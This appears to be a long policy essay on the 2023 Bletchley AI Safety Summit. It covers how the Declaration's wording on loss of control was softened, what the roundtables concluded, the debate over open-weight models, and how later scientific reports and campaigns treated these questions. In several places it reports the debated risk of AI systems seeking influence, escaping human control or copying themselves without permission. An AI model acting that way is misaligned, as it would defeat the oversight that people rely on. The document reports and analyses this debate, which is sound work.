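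The wording had been stronger two weeks earlier, in a draft dated 16 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted that draft, and the table compares it with the final text.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
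| Where the harm would come from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Importance of misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| What loss of control means | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

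The final version kept the word "catastrophic" but dropped "dangerous". The last row shows the most important change. In the draft, AI systems might want influence, which LeCun said they would have no reason to want. In the final version, a system only has to do something its makers did not intend, as the boat that crashed to score points did. Someone who agreed with LeCun about dominance could accept the Declaration's sentence on control but not the draft's.

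It is unclear who asked for the change. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented Sunak in the negotiations, told MPs on 8 November that the declaration had to be kept "relatively high-level", but he would not describe the negotiations (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

Governments with very different opinions could endorse the resulting text because "catastrophic harm" could mean human extinction or a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. A government's endorsement therefore shows that it took severe risks from AI seriously, but not whether it believed the extinction warnings.

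### What the "shared consensus" covered

In the Chair's Summary, the UK Government described the Declaration as "recognising a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". The Declaration itself does not contain the word "consensus". In it, the countries wrote more cautiously that their agenda would include "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks, which implies that they did not have one yet.

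The Chair's Summary, written by British officials, reported that participants had agreed on "the urgency of establishing a shared international consensus" about what frontier AI could do and what risks it posed. It also called the existing understanding of frontier AI "fragmented and incomplete".

The two uses of "consensus" are compatible if they refer to different things. Governments agreed that AI brought opportunities and risks and that they should work together on them, but they did not agree on how capable the models were or would become, or on how dangerous that made them. The Chair's Summary is therefore more accurate as a whole than in its opening bullet points, which state that there was consensus but not how little it covered.

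The opening also overstates the agreement on testing. In it, the British government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release. In the statement on safety testing that they accepted, participants only "acknowledged" that such tests should happen, and governments "plan" to invest in the ability to run them.

### Extinction and democracy at the roundtables

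Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the third roundtable, on loss of control. The UK government's summary starts with a point LeCun often made, that current systems generally fail when they have to plan towards a goal over time. Participants then concluded, as Stuart Russell had, that future models would probably get better at this.

The summary states that current models posed no existential risk and that it was "unclear whether we could ever develop systems" that would substantially escape human control. It also states that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future models, a question it calls "an active discussion among AI researchers".

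Government scientists had already used the phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out" in Annex A, which Sunak's officials released a week before. They probably brought it to the meeting or added it when they wrote up the discussion, so the roundtable's conclusion is weak evidence that its experts reached the same view independently. The description of the debate also became calmer. In October officials called loss of control "hotly disputed" and the debate on existential risk "loud and contentious". By 1 November the debate was described as "active", although LeCun, Ng and Hinton had spent the previous three days arguing about it in public.

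The same group considered much stronger action than the Declaration did. According to the summary, it might be suitable to further restrict some frontier development or "potentially even" pause it. This is surprising because the group was unsure whether uncontrollable systems were possible, but it follows the same precautionary reasoning as Sunak's speech.

Marietje Schaake's roundtable, the fourth, was much less tentative and called the risks of known frontier AI "an existential threat" to democracy and human rights. Participants wanted technical tests of AI models to include their effects on society, and governments to show through their own purchasing how to evaluate the technology. They also asked for ordinary citizens, including young people, to sit on government advisory boards.

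British officials softened some of this in the Chair's Summary a day later. The summary mentioned "suggestions" that AI's effects on society could be "an urgent threat" to democracy and people's rights, but it no longer called the threat existential and didn't say who had made the suggestions. Officials also left out the possible pause, so they toned down bold claims from both sides.

But the Chair's Summary treats the two subjects differently. In the same part, it says participants "recognised" that harms from misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were "particularly pressing". "Recognised" implies that a claim is true, whereas "suggested" does not. A reader of the summary would not guess that the group on loss of control had been so unsure, or that the group on democracy had been so certain.

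The document records the disagreement about priorities. Participants had "a range of views" on which risks should come first, and many thought that governments should tackle present and future harms at the same time. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, told MPs that the press had "massively oversold" the division between campaigners worried about present harms and companies worried about existential ones. He said the companies also worked on bias. He was right that the two groups were not entirely separate, but he had helped to run the summit and had an obvious reason to play down the disagreement.

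### Open models at the roundtables

Politico reported on 3 November that participants had discussed open source heavily, and it counted seven mentions of the subject in the summaries of the first day. Two of the seven are in descriptions of the sessions that officials had written in advance. The other five come from three roundtables:

- **Unpredictable advances**, under Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accounts for three. Participants credited "open access models" with benefits such as transparency and research, but noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release. They thought this deserved "particular concern" because of misuse, and asked for an open discussion of the balance.
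- **International policy**, under Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, accounts for one. Participants observed that open-source models could spread quickly between countries.
- **The scientific community**, under Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, accounts for one. Scientists needed to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and the size of the model mattered.

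McLean's group added that "epistemic modesty is crucial". Its advice not to claim more than one knows was good for both sides. The group also wanted models to have "non-removable off switches". That is hard to reconcile with open release, because anyone who has the weights can modify the model and run it on their own computer.

The sixth roundtable was about national policy. Its agenda explicitly included licensing and approaches to open-source models, which was the clearest instruction any session had to discuss rules for such models. The session's summary gives no conclusion on either topic, and there is no public record that the participants discussed rules for open models. They may have failed to agree, or they may have spent their time on other things.

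The Chair's Summary lists open source sixth among eight items for participants to return to at later meetings. The British government wrote that there had been "a debate about open-source models", and set their possible dangers against gains in innovation and transparency, "including with respect to safety techniques". That last phrase is the closest any of the summit's documents comes to the joint statement's main argument, but it still differs greatly from it. Officials recorded that openness might help people share safety methods, whereas the signatories had claimed that public access makes the technology itself safer.

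Some of the signatories' other concerns received more attention in the summit's documents. McLean's group warned against repeating the concentration of power that had happened with the internet, and the Chair's Summary mentions market concentration, monopoly and barriers to entry.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who took part in the roundtables, told Politico that there was "no real consensus on this". She compared the arguments for open source to saying that anyone can have a gun, but added that banning open source would give all the power to the big companies.

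Clifford's evidence suggests why the Declaration omits open source. When the committee's chairman asked which points had been hardest to agree on, Clifford began with open source. He called the debate "increasingly polarised" and said that it "came up in the communiqué and the roundtables". If governments discussed open source while negotiating the Declaration and then left it out, they probably could not agree on wording. Clifford's other two unresolved questions were whether "safety" should include bias and unequal economic effects, and what to do about the small number of companies able to build the largest models. He did not list the probability of extinction, which the Declaration avoids discussing.

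British ministers sounded friendlier to open models in interviews than in the documents. Dowden told Politico that he set a "very high bar" for restrictions because he had seen tiny start-ups become billion-dollar companies within months by using open source. He chaired a discussion of international priorities that same day, but the UK government's summary of it does not mention open source. By May 2024 Sunak had also committed to "a very high bar for any restrictions on open source", according to Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*.

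### Meta and Mistral in the testing session

Sunak met a smaller group on 2 November to discuss safety testing. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had invited seven companies that had already made voluntary promises to the White House, and added Elon Musk's company and Mistral. He called Mistral "an important voice to have at the table" because it concentrated on open source. The British government had therefore deliberately invited a company from the open-source side in addition to Meta, which had a place anyway.

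Clifford said all nine developers signed up. According to the UK government's statement of the outcome, the participants supported testing models for "potentially harmful capabilities", especially those relevant to national security, before and after release. Governments would share the results with one another when it was safe to do so.

Clifford told the committee that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had joined in good faith. The statement also does not explain what should happen if a model fails a test. That is the crucial question for Meta and Mistral, which could not recall published weights.

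The statement does not mention open models either, although they need a different sort of test. Clifford explained that testers should have a model in the form the public will get. For a chatbot, that means access to the chatbot, but if the developer is going to publish everything, "the testing really needs to happen on the full model" and to cover what it can do after someone retrains it. Meta and Mistral could accept the statement without changing their plans to publish weights, so their participation does not show that they had come to share the worries about open release.

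### The commission for a scientific report

The governments' main response to the lack of scientific agreement was the "State of the Science" report, which all the countries present welcomed. On 2 November, the British government announced that Yoshua Bengio would chair the writing group, supported by leading academics and an advisory panel with representatives from the participating countries.

Clifford said that the IPCC had inspired the report, although he was wary of the comparison. He said governments needed "something of a consensus" on the state of the technology and the science before they could make progress together. Like Sunak, he was describing a consensus he hoped to achieve. The authors would summarise existing research without making recommendations. They had about six months, because the next summit was due in South Korea in the spring or summer.

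The choice of chairman was awkward for a project meant to represent the whole field. Bengio was one of the most eminent scientists in AI, but he had also signed the leading warnings of 2023. Four days earlier, LeCun had accused him of giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. The project's balance therefore depended largely on who else took part. Clifford said that the British government had asked countries not to nominate people with "big commercial interests". This would probably have excluded LeCun, who worked for Meta, and everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not sceptics at universities.

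Clifford's account of who would write the report also differed from the Chair's Summary. He told MPs that the national panel would provide the expertise and that a small secretariat, with no academic experts in AI, would "physically type the report". In the Chair's Summary, academics write the report and the panel advises them. The difference affects whether scientists gathered by Bengio or experts nominated by governments would decide how to describe a disagreement. The later reports, with their large teams of expert authors, followed the plan in the Chair's Summary.

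### Whether the joint statement changed anything

Mozilla and Columbia released the joint statement on 30 or 31 October, and by 2 November the British government was writing about a debate on open-source models. Most of what the signatories might claim credit for was already in place before the statement came out, although the timing suggests influence.

The UK Government published the summit's programme on 16 October, two weeks before the joint statement, and it already listed open source as a topic for two of the roundtables. Milligan and Deutsch reported on 19 October that Britain had proposed the scientific report in papers accompanying the draft Declaration, so that idea also came before the joint statement and that month's quarrel on X.

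Officials had also heard the case for openness at the government's own consultation events. Participants said that open-source AI could give Britain a competitive advantage and that most real uses of AI would depend on open models. They also warned of regulatory capture by large companies, many of them foreign. The benefits of openness and the risk of regulatory capture were two of the dissenters' main arguments.

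The Declaration offered the least opportunity for influence. Officials planned to settle its wording by 25 October, and Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) notes that Politico was analysing leaked versions on the 26th. Negotiators may have missed their deadline, but the only substantial change visible in the text concerns loss of control, which the joint statement does not discuss. LeCun's criticism is a slightly more plausible cause, since the new wording suits him. But nothing connects the edit to him, and any of the 28 governments could have wanted a milder text for its own reasons.

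The Chair's Summary was open to influence for longer. Technology secretary Michelle Donelan told participants that their discussions would "set the tone" of the document, which was due the next day (UK government, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). Many signatories' organisations attended, and someone could have raised the joint statement. Schaake had signed it and chaired a roundtable, but her group's summary is about democracy, rights and existing law, and does not mention open models. She may have influenced the official record a good deal without the joint statement having any effect.

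None of the summit's documents mentions the joint statement. Clifford and Mian did not mention it either, although the committee asked them more than a hundred questions and open source came up several times. Clifford did respond to the other strand of dissent. He disagreed with "some commentators" who had called the government's approach regulatory capture, and pointed out that the testing fell on very large corporations, not small firms. The organisers had evidently heard the public criticism by the following week. Clifford's answer addresses Ng's complaint about the cost to start-ups, but not LeCun's worry that rules for the largest developers could stop them from publishing weights that everyone else uses.

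The statement's organisers had the most reason to claim that it had worked, but they later described the summit as unfavourable to open source. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, from February 2025, Mark Surman said that open source had been "wrongly and cynically painted as the bad guy" at Bletchley. Mozilla Ventures' *At the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) repeats a colleague's milder judgement that the summit treated open source "as a security risk". The trade publication ITPro had reached a similar conclusion soon after the event in *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, under the heading "Open source still left out in the cold".

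The documents fit the milder version better. Yi Zeng's group did single out open models as a concern, and nobody recorded the view that openness protects people. But officials listed benefits alongside risks whenever they weighed openness, and no text from the summit proposes restricting open models specifically. Surman may have been describing the mood in the rooms, which the summaries would not show.

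## What the signatories and later summits did next

If the dissent had a lasting effect, it mostly came after Bletchley, and the likely routes were the scientific report that governments commissioned there and the signatories themselves. The report's writers had to decide how to describe an argument among their own colleagues. The signatories went on to new campaigns, and a few took government posts.

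### Signatories who worked on the scientific report

Three signatories of the joint statement, Alondra Nelson, Arvind Narayanan and Marietje Schaake, were senior advisers on all three editions of the report. The first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was an interim edition published in May 2024. Two other signatories, Deborah Raji and Shayne Longpre, helped write it and the full edition of January 2025. Neither helped write the February 2026 edition, but another signatory, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, reviewed it informally. Mozilla, Hugging Face and Meta reviewed drafts of the 2025 and 2026 editions.

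LeCun and Ng, the two most prominent critics of the extinction warnings, are not named as contributors to any edition of the report. Thomas Dietterich, another critic, who had complained about the "AI-doomer" perspective of a survey of AI researchers, advised on all three editions. Among those worried about extinction, Stuart Russell also advised on all three, and Geoffrey Hinton advised on the last two.

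Five signatories among 75 experts in 2024, or 96 in 2025, could not have dictated the text. Senior advisers comment on drafts, the writers decide what to accept, and Yoshua Bengio has final responsibility as chair. There is also no evidence that anyone was invited because of the joint statement. Nelson had led the White House's science policy office and Schaake had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, so both were obvious choices anyway.

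### How the three editions describe the disagreement

The table gives short passages from each edition on the two subjects of the 2023 dispute.

| Edition | Loss of control | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | "Experts disagree about how plausible loss-of-control scenarios are" | No section of their own |
| January 2025 | "Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely" | "High-level consensus" that marginal risk is the right test |
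| February 2026 | "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly" | Marginal risk is "one approach", and "complex in practice" |

In 2024, Bengio and the other contributors described a "broad consensus" that the AI systems of the day were not capable enough to escape human control. They never claimed that experts agreed about future systems. They ended by citing an "urgent need to broker consensus", which is a strange phrase in a scientific report because scientists are supposed to agree on the basis of evidence rather than negotiate as diplomats do.

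The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called the probability of loss of control "particularly contested" and gave the sceptics' arguments more room. It said that predictions about AI's abilities do not justify the concern without a reason to think a system would use those abilities against people. LeCun had made much the same distinction between intelligence and the desire to dominate. The report also conceded that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes", which was Ng's complaint. It gave computer viruses as an example of a loss of control that was not catastrophic, since they have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

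The contributors also criticised the worried side's mathematics. In some models, most of the goals a very capable system might learn would lead it to evade human control. But some of the main models use the false simplifying assumption that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. The contributors therefore thought the models could not show that such behaviour was likely in practice.

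By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were also explaining the sceptics' reasons. Some sceptics think AI will never have the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues cite four works for these views and six for the view that extinction is plausible. This is a considerable improvement on October 2023, when British officials cited a single magazine article for the sceptics.

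The writers traced the disagreement to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy them. Researchers can investigate each question, which makes this more useful to a minister than a list of signatures. But these passages refer only to "some experts" and "others" without giving proportions, so the field could be split evenly or nine to one.

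Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI agents could not yet work independently for long enough to escape human control. Experts agreed on this point more than any other, but it has also become dated the fastest. At the time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. They now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This does not show that they could escape control, but the report's reassurance on this point is no longer reliable.

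The interim edition had a page for formal dissent, headed "Differing views". Only members nominated by governments and international organisations could use it, and Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland was the only one who did. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on human rights and on AI's effects on education and democracy. The later editions have no such page, so readers cannot tell whether any nominated experts still objected to the final text.

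The first two editions had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, and left most of these subjects to a new United Nations panel. They reasoned that a careful review is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest. The change removed much of the subject matter that Raji, Joy Buolamwini and Abeba Birhane had worked on. The later editions gave a better hearing to people who doubted the extinction warnings but less space to those who wanted more attention to present harms.

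### The short-lived consensus on marginal risk

The signatories' ideas appear most clearly in the report's treatment of open-weight models. The 2025 edition was the first with a section on these models, and its contributors wrote of a "high-level consensus" that people should judge open release by its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues, several of them signatories, had proposed a test for marginal risk in early 2024. Kapoor and Seger both helped write the 2025 edition.

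The consensus was to measure marginal risk, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whether a particular model adds too much of it. The section does not mention the joint statement, so the influence seems to have come through the research paper.

Still, the contributors went further than the summit's documents by writing that, in general, the more open a model is, the greater the benefit "for innovation and safety oversight". The signatories had also expected openness to improve competition, but the contributors were less sure. Open models probably help small companies that build applications. But a large company that publishes a model can adopt outsiders' improvements for free and recruit the people who made them, so the effect on competition between model developers is uncertain.

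In 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped the word "consensus" from their description of the test, which they now thought difficult to apply. They also wrote that developers should test an open-weight model for dangers before publishing it, including dangers that could appear once other people modify it. This comes close to a recommendation, although they say their report makes no specific policy recommendations. They still listed the benefits of open release, and presented the arguments for both special requirements and special exemptions for open models.

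The United States nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2024 and 2025 editions, but it is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition. This change had nothing to do with the dissent. By then Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, and the new administration was hostile to international oversight of AI. The 2026 edition described scientific opinion more carefully than before, but agreement among governments had narrowed.

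### The letter to Biden and the AI Alliance

Signatories also worked through campaigns and organisations, starting within days of the summit. LeCun signed a letter to President Biden, led by investors at Andreessen Horowitz, which warned that Biden's new executive order could restrict open source AI. The order is enough to explain the letter, because Biden issued it on 30 October, when the joint statement was barely public, and investors in AI start-ups had an obvious reason to object. The letter's argument did resemble that of the joint statement, which Anjney Midha of the same firm had signed.

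On 5 December, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance with about 50 founding members. *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists Hugging Face, Stability AI, the Linux Foundation, the physics laboratory CERN and more than a dozen academic institutions among them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were absent. Staff from Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation had also signed the joint statement.

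They also left the same question unanswered. When asked what the alliance meant by "open", IBM's Sriram Raghavan said he did not want to give a view yet and hoped a working group would define several levels of openness. Lazzaro noted that this suited Meta, which would now help to define the word after researchers had called its claim that Llama 2 was open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest".

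In Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, the literary scholar Wai Chee Dimock added that openness should cover where training data comes from and how companies treat the people who label it. A day after the alliance began, Meta announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion photos from Facebook and Instagram. Even so, Dimock thought that Llama, which outsiders could inspect, might prove less unsafe than OpenAI's products.

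Neither Lazzaro nor Dimock mentions the joint statement. An alliance of 50 organisations usually takes months to negotiate, and the statement was only five weeks old. Commercial rivalry is a more likely cause of the alliance than the statement, since Meta and IBM stood to gain if customers did not have to depend on OpenAI, Microsoft or Google.

By 2026 the AI Alliance had more than 200 member organisations, and LeCun became its chief science adviser when it launched Project Tapestry. The project aims to let institutions in many countries train one large open model together. Each would keep control of its own data and adapt the shared model to its own language, laws and industries. The alliance, one of the camps in the 2023 campaign for openness, also makes a fair criticism of that campaign. It argues that existing open-weight models have not spread control very far, because their developers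 still choose the training data, the design and the objectives.

In the announcement of Project Tapestry, LeCun repeated his old argument that "a handful of private entities" should not control AI. But the reasons he and the alliance gave were national independence and cultural diversity. The announcement does not mention safety, although the alliance had promised "open, safe, responsible AI" in 2023. This may reflect what governments wanted to buy in 2026, when many worried about depending on American or Chinese models. The announcement does little to support the joint statement's claim that openness makes AI safer.

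### Mozilla's later campaigns

The organisers' work has much better documented links to the joint statement. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote jointly to the US Commerce Department, which was collecting opinions on open models. They asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about whether and how to regulate the publication of such models, according to Mozilla (2024). Leaders of both organisations had signed the joint statement. The 2024 request was more practical than the statement's because it went to officials who were considering a specific policy.

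The Mozilla Foundation also helped convene 30 economists and other experts, including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, for its *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. Two of them, Karim Lakhani and Andrea Renda, were among the joint statement's 82 named signatories. The economists' statement is undated and does not mention the joint statement, but a connection is very likely because Mozilla helped organise both.

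The economists were more careful about safety than the joint statement's signatories had been, because they separated two meanings of the word:

- **Making AI products safe for their users.** They thought open source was "generally a boon" here, since it helps outsiders to audit products and encourages companies to compete on safety.
- **Keeping AI away from malicious users.** They acknowledged a "vigorous debate" about whether wider access creates new risks, and suggested that national security agencies might need to limit misuse.

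The joint statement's slogan, that openness is "an antidote, not a poison", fits the first meaning much better than the second. The economists still asked governments to promote open source AI instead of restricting it, mainly because they expected large economic benefits. They compared it to encryption, which made online commerce possible even though politicians in the early days of the internet feared it would help criminals communicate. A weakness of this comparison is that encryption mainly protects information, whereas a model that is good at finding software faults is as useful for attack as for defence.

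The Mozilla Foundation's undated petition *Add Your Name* is also more cautious than the joint statement. It asks for openness "with safeguards to prevent misuse" and for enforceable regulation instead of self-regulation. The joint statement's signatories conceded that people could misuse open models, but did not ask for safeguards against this.

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia, which had coordinated the joint statement, brought researchers to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) lists 51 participants, 13 of whom were among the statement's 82 named signatories. The participants produced a research agenda on five subjects: definitions of harm, safety tools for open models, programs that detect harmful content, the risks of AI agents, and ways to involve the public.

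The agenda was a large advance on the joint statement because it described work that somebody could do. For example, developers often cannot tell which filter for harmful content works best in a given language, so the participants proposed open, standard tests. They also discussed agents, which can cause harm through a series of actions that each look innocent. Filters on text or images are of limited use against this. But the participants mostly asked how to make open models safer, rather than whether a developer should publish the weights of a dangerous one.

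Guests came from well beyond the 2023 coalition. Dawn Song and David Krueger attended, though both had co-written *Managing AI Risks*, which warned of an irreversible loss of control. Staff from Google DeepMind and the American government's AI safety institute also attended. Raji, Song, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani also contributed to the international scientific report, as did Guillaume Avrin, France's representative on its panel. By late 2024, people from both sides of the Bletchley dispute were often working on the same projects.

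The convening is the clearest case of continuity with the joint statement. Mozilla's account of the convening does not mention the statement, but François and colleagues describe it in the proceedings. The French government co-sponsored the convening as an official event before its own summit in Paris, and France's AI minister gave the closing remarks. The organisers of the dissent therefore had a formal place in the preparations for Paris, which they had not had for Bletchley.

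### Openness at the later summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and Mistral, two leading developers of open-weight models, promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was stricter than the Bletchley statement on testing, which did not specify what should happen when a model failed. The commitment was voluntary, and each company could set its own limits.

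The Paris summit of February 2025 was more favourable to openness than the Bletchley summit, whose declaration had not mentioned open models. President Macron's special envoy for the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot, had signed the joint statement with the École normale supérieure as her affiliation. Another signatory, Jean-Noël Barrot, had become France's foreign minister. The countries that endorsed the Paris statement listed among their priorities that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and also wanted to avoid market concentration.

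Openness therefore had more weight in Paris, although the wording was vague. "Open" comes first in a list of seven adjectives, but the governments did not define it or claim that openness makes AI safer. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, and the United States, home to most leading AI companies, refused to endorse the text.

France had good reasons of its own to favour open models, including the success of Mistral, so the joint statement may not have shaped the summit, even though one signatory, Bouverot, prepared it. In September 2023, some six weeks before the statement, the French government had appointed her to co-chair an expert committee on AI. LeCun, Arthur Mensch and Cédric O, who also went on to sign, were members. It is more plausible that these French experts and officials already favoured openness when they signed than that the statement converted them.

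Events outside France also favoured openness. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that Bengio and colleagues describe as comparable to leading closed ones. That made restrictions on Western open models look less useful. In July the Trump administration, which had little interest in the warnings of 2023, used its AI Action Plan to encourage American companies to release open models, partly because the United States would gain influence if the rest of the world adopted them.

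India hosted the next summit in February 2026. In a foreword to that month's edition of the scientific report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, called "responsible openness of AI models" essential, along with fair access to data and computing power. The British minister's foreword does not mention openness. India sees open models as a way for poorer countries to use AI without paying to train it. The joint statement made this argument only indirectly, in its call for lower barriers to entry.

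### Maria Ressa and the call for red lines

The signatories' later choices showed that they had never been a united group. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, the fourth name on the joint statement, announced a call for AI "red lines" in a speech at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed the call, including Hinton and Bengio. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI should never be allowed to do, and they listed loss of human control among the dangers. Their examples of possible bans included designing biological weapons, impersonating people, mass surveillance, and AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

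Ressa's two signatures are consistent, because the joint statement did not rule out binding limits. But some of these red lines would be hard to reconcile with unrestricted open release. A company that runs a closed model can at least try to stop it from copying itself or helping with a weapon, but once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to do either. Ressa had joined Hinton and Bengio in supporting a policy that might restrict the models LeCun wanted to protect. She is the only link between the call and the joint statement, and her long campaign against online disinformation gave her reasons to sign both.

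A month later, Hinton and Bengio signed another call, from the Future of Life Institute, for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. This went further than Sunak's argument in 2023 that governments could take precautions before experts agreed that the danger was real.
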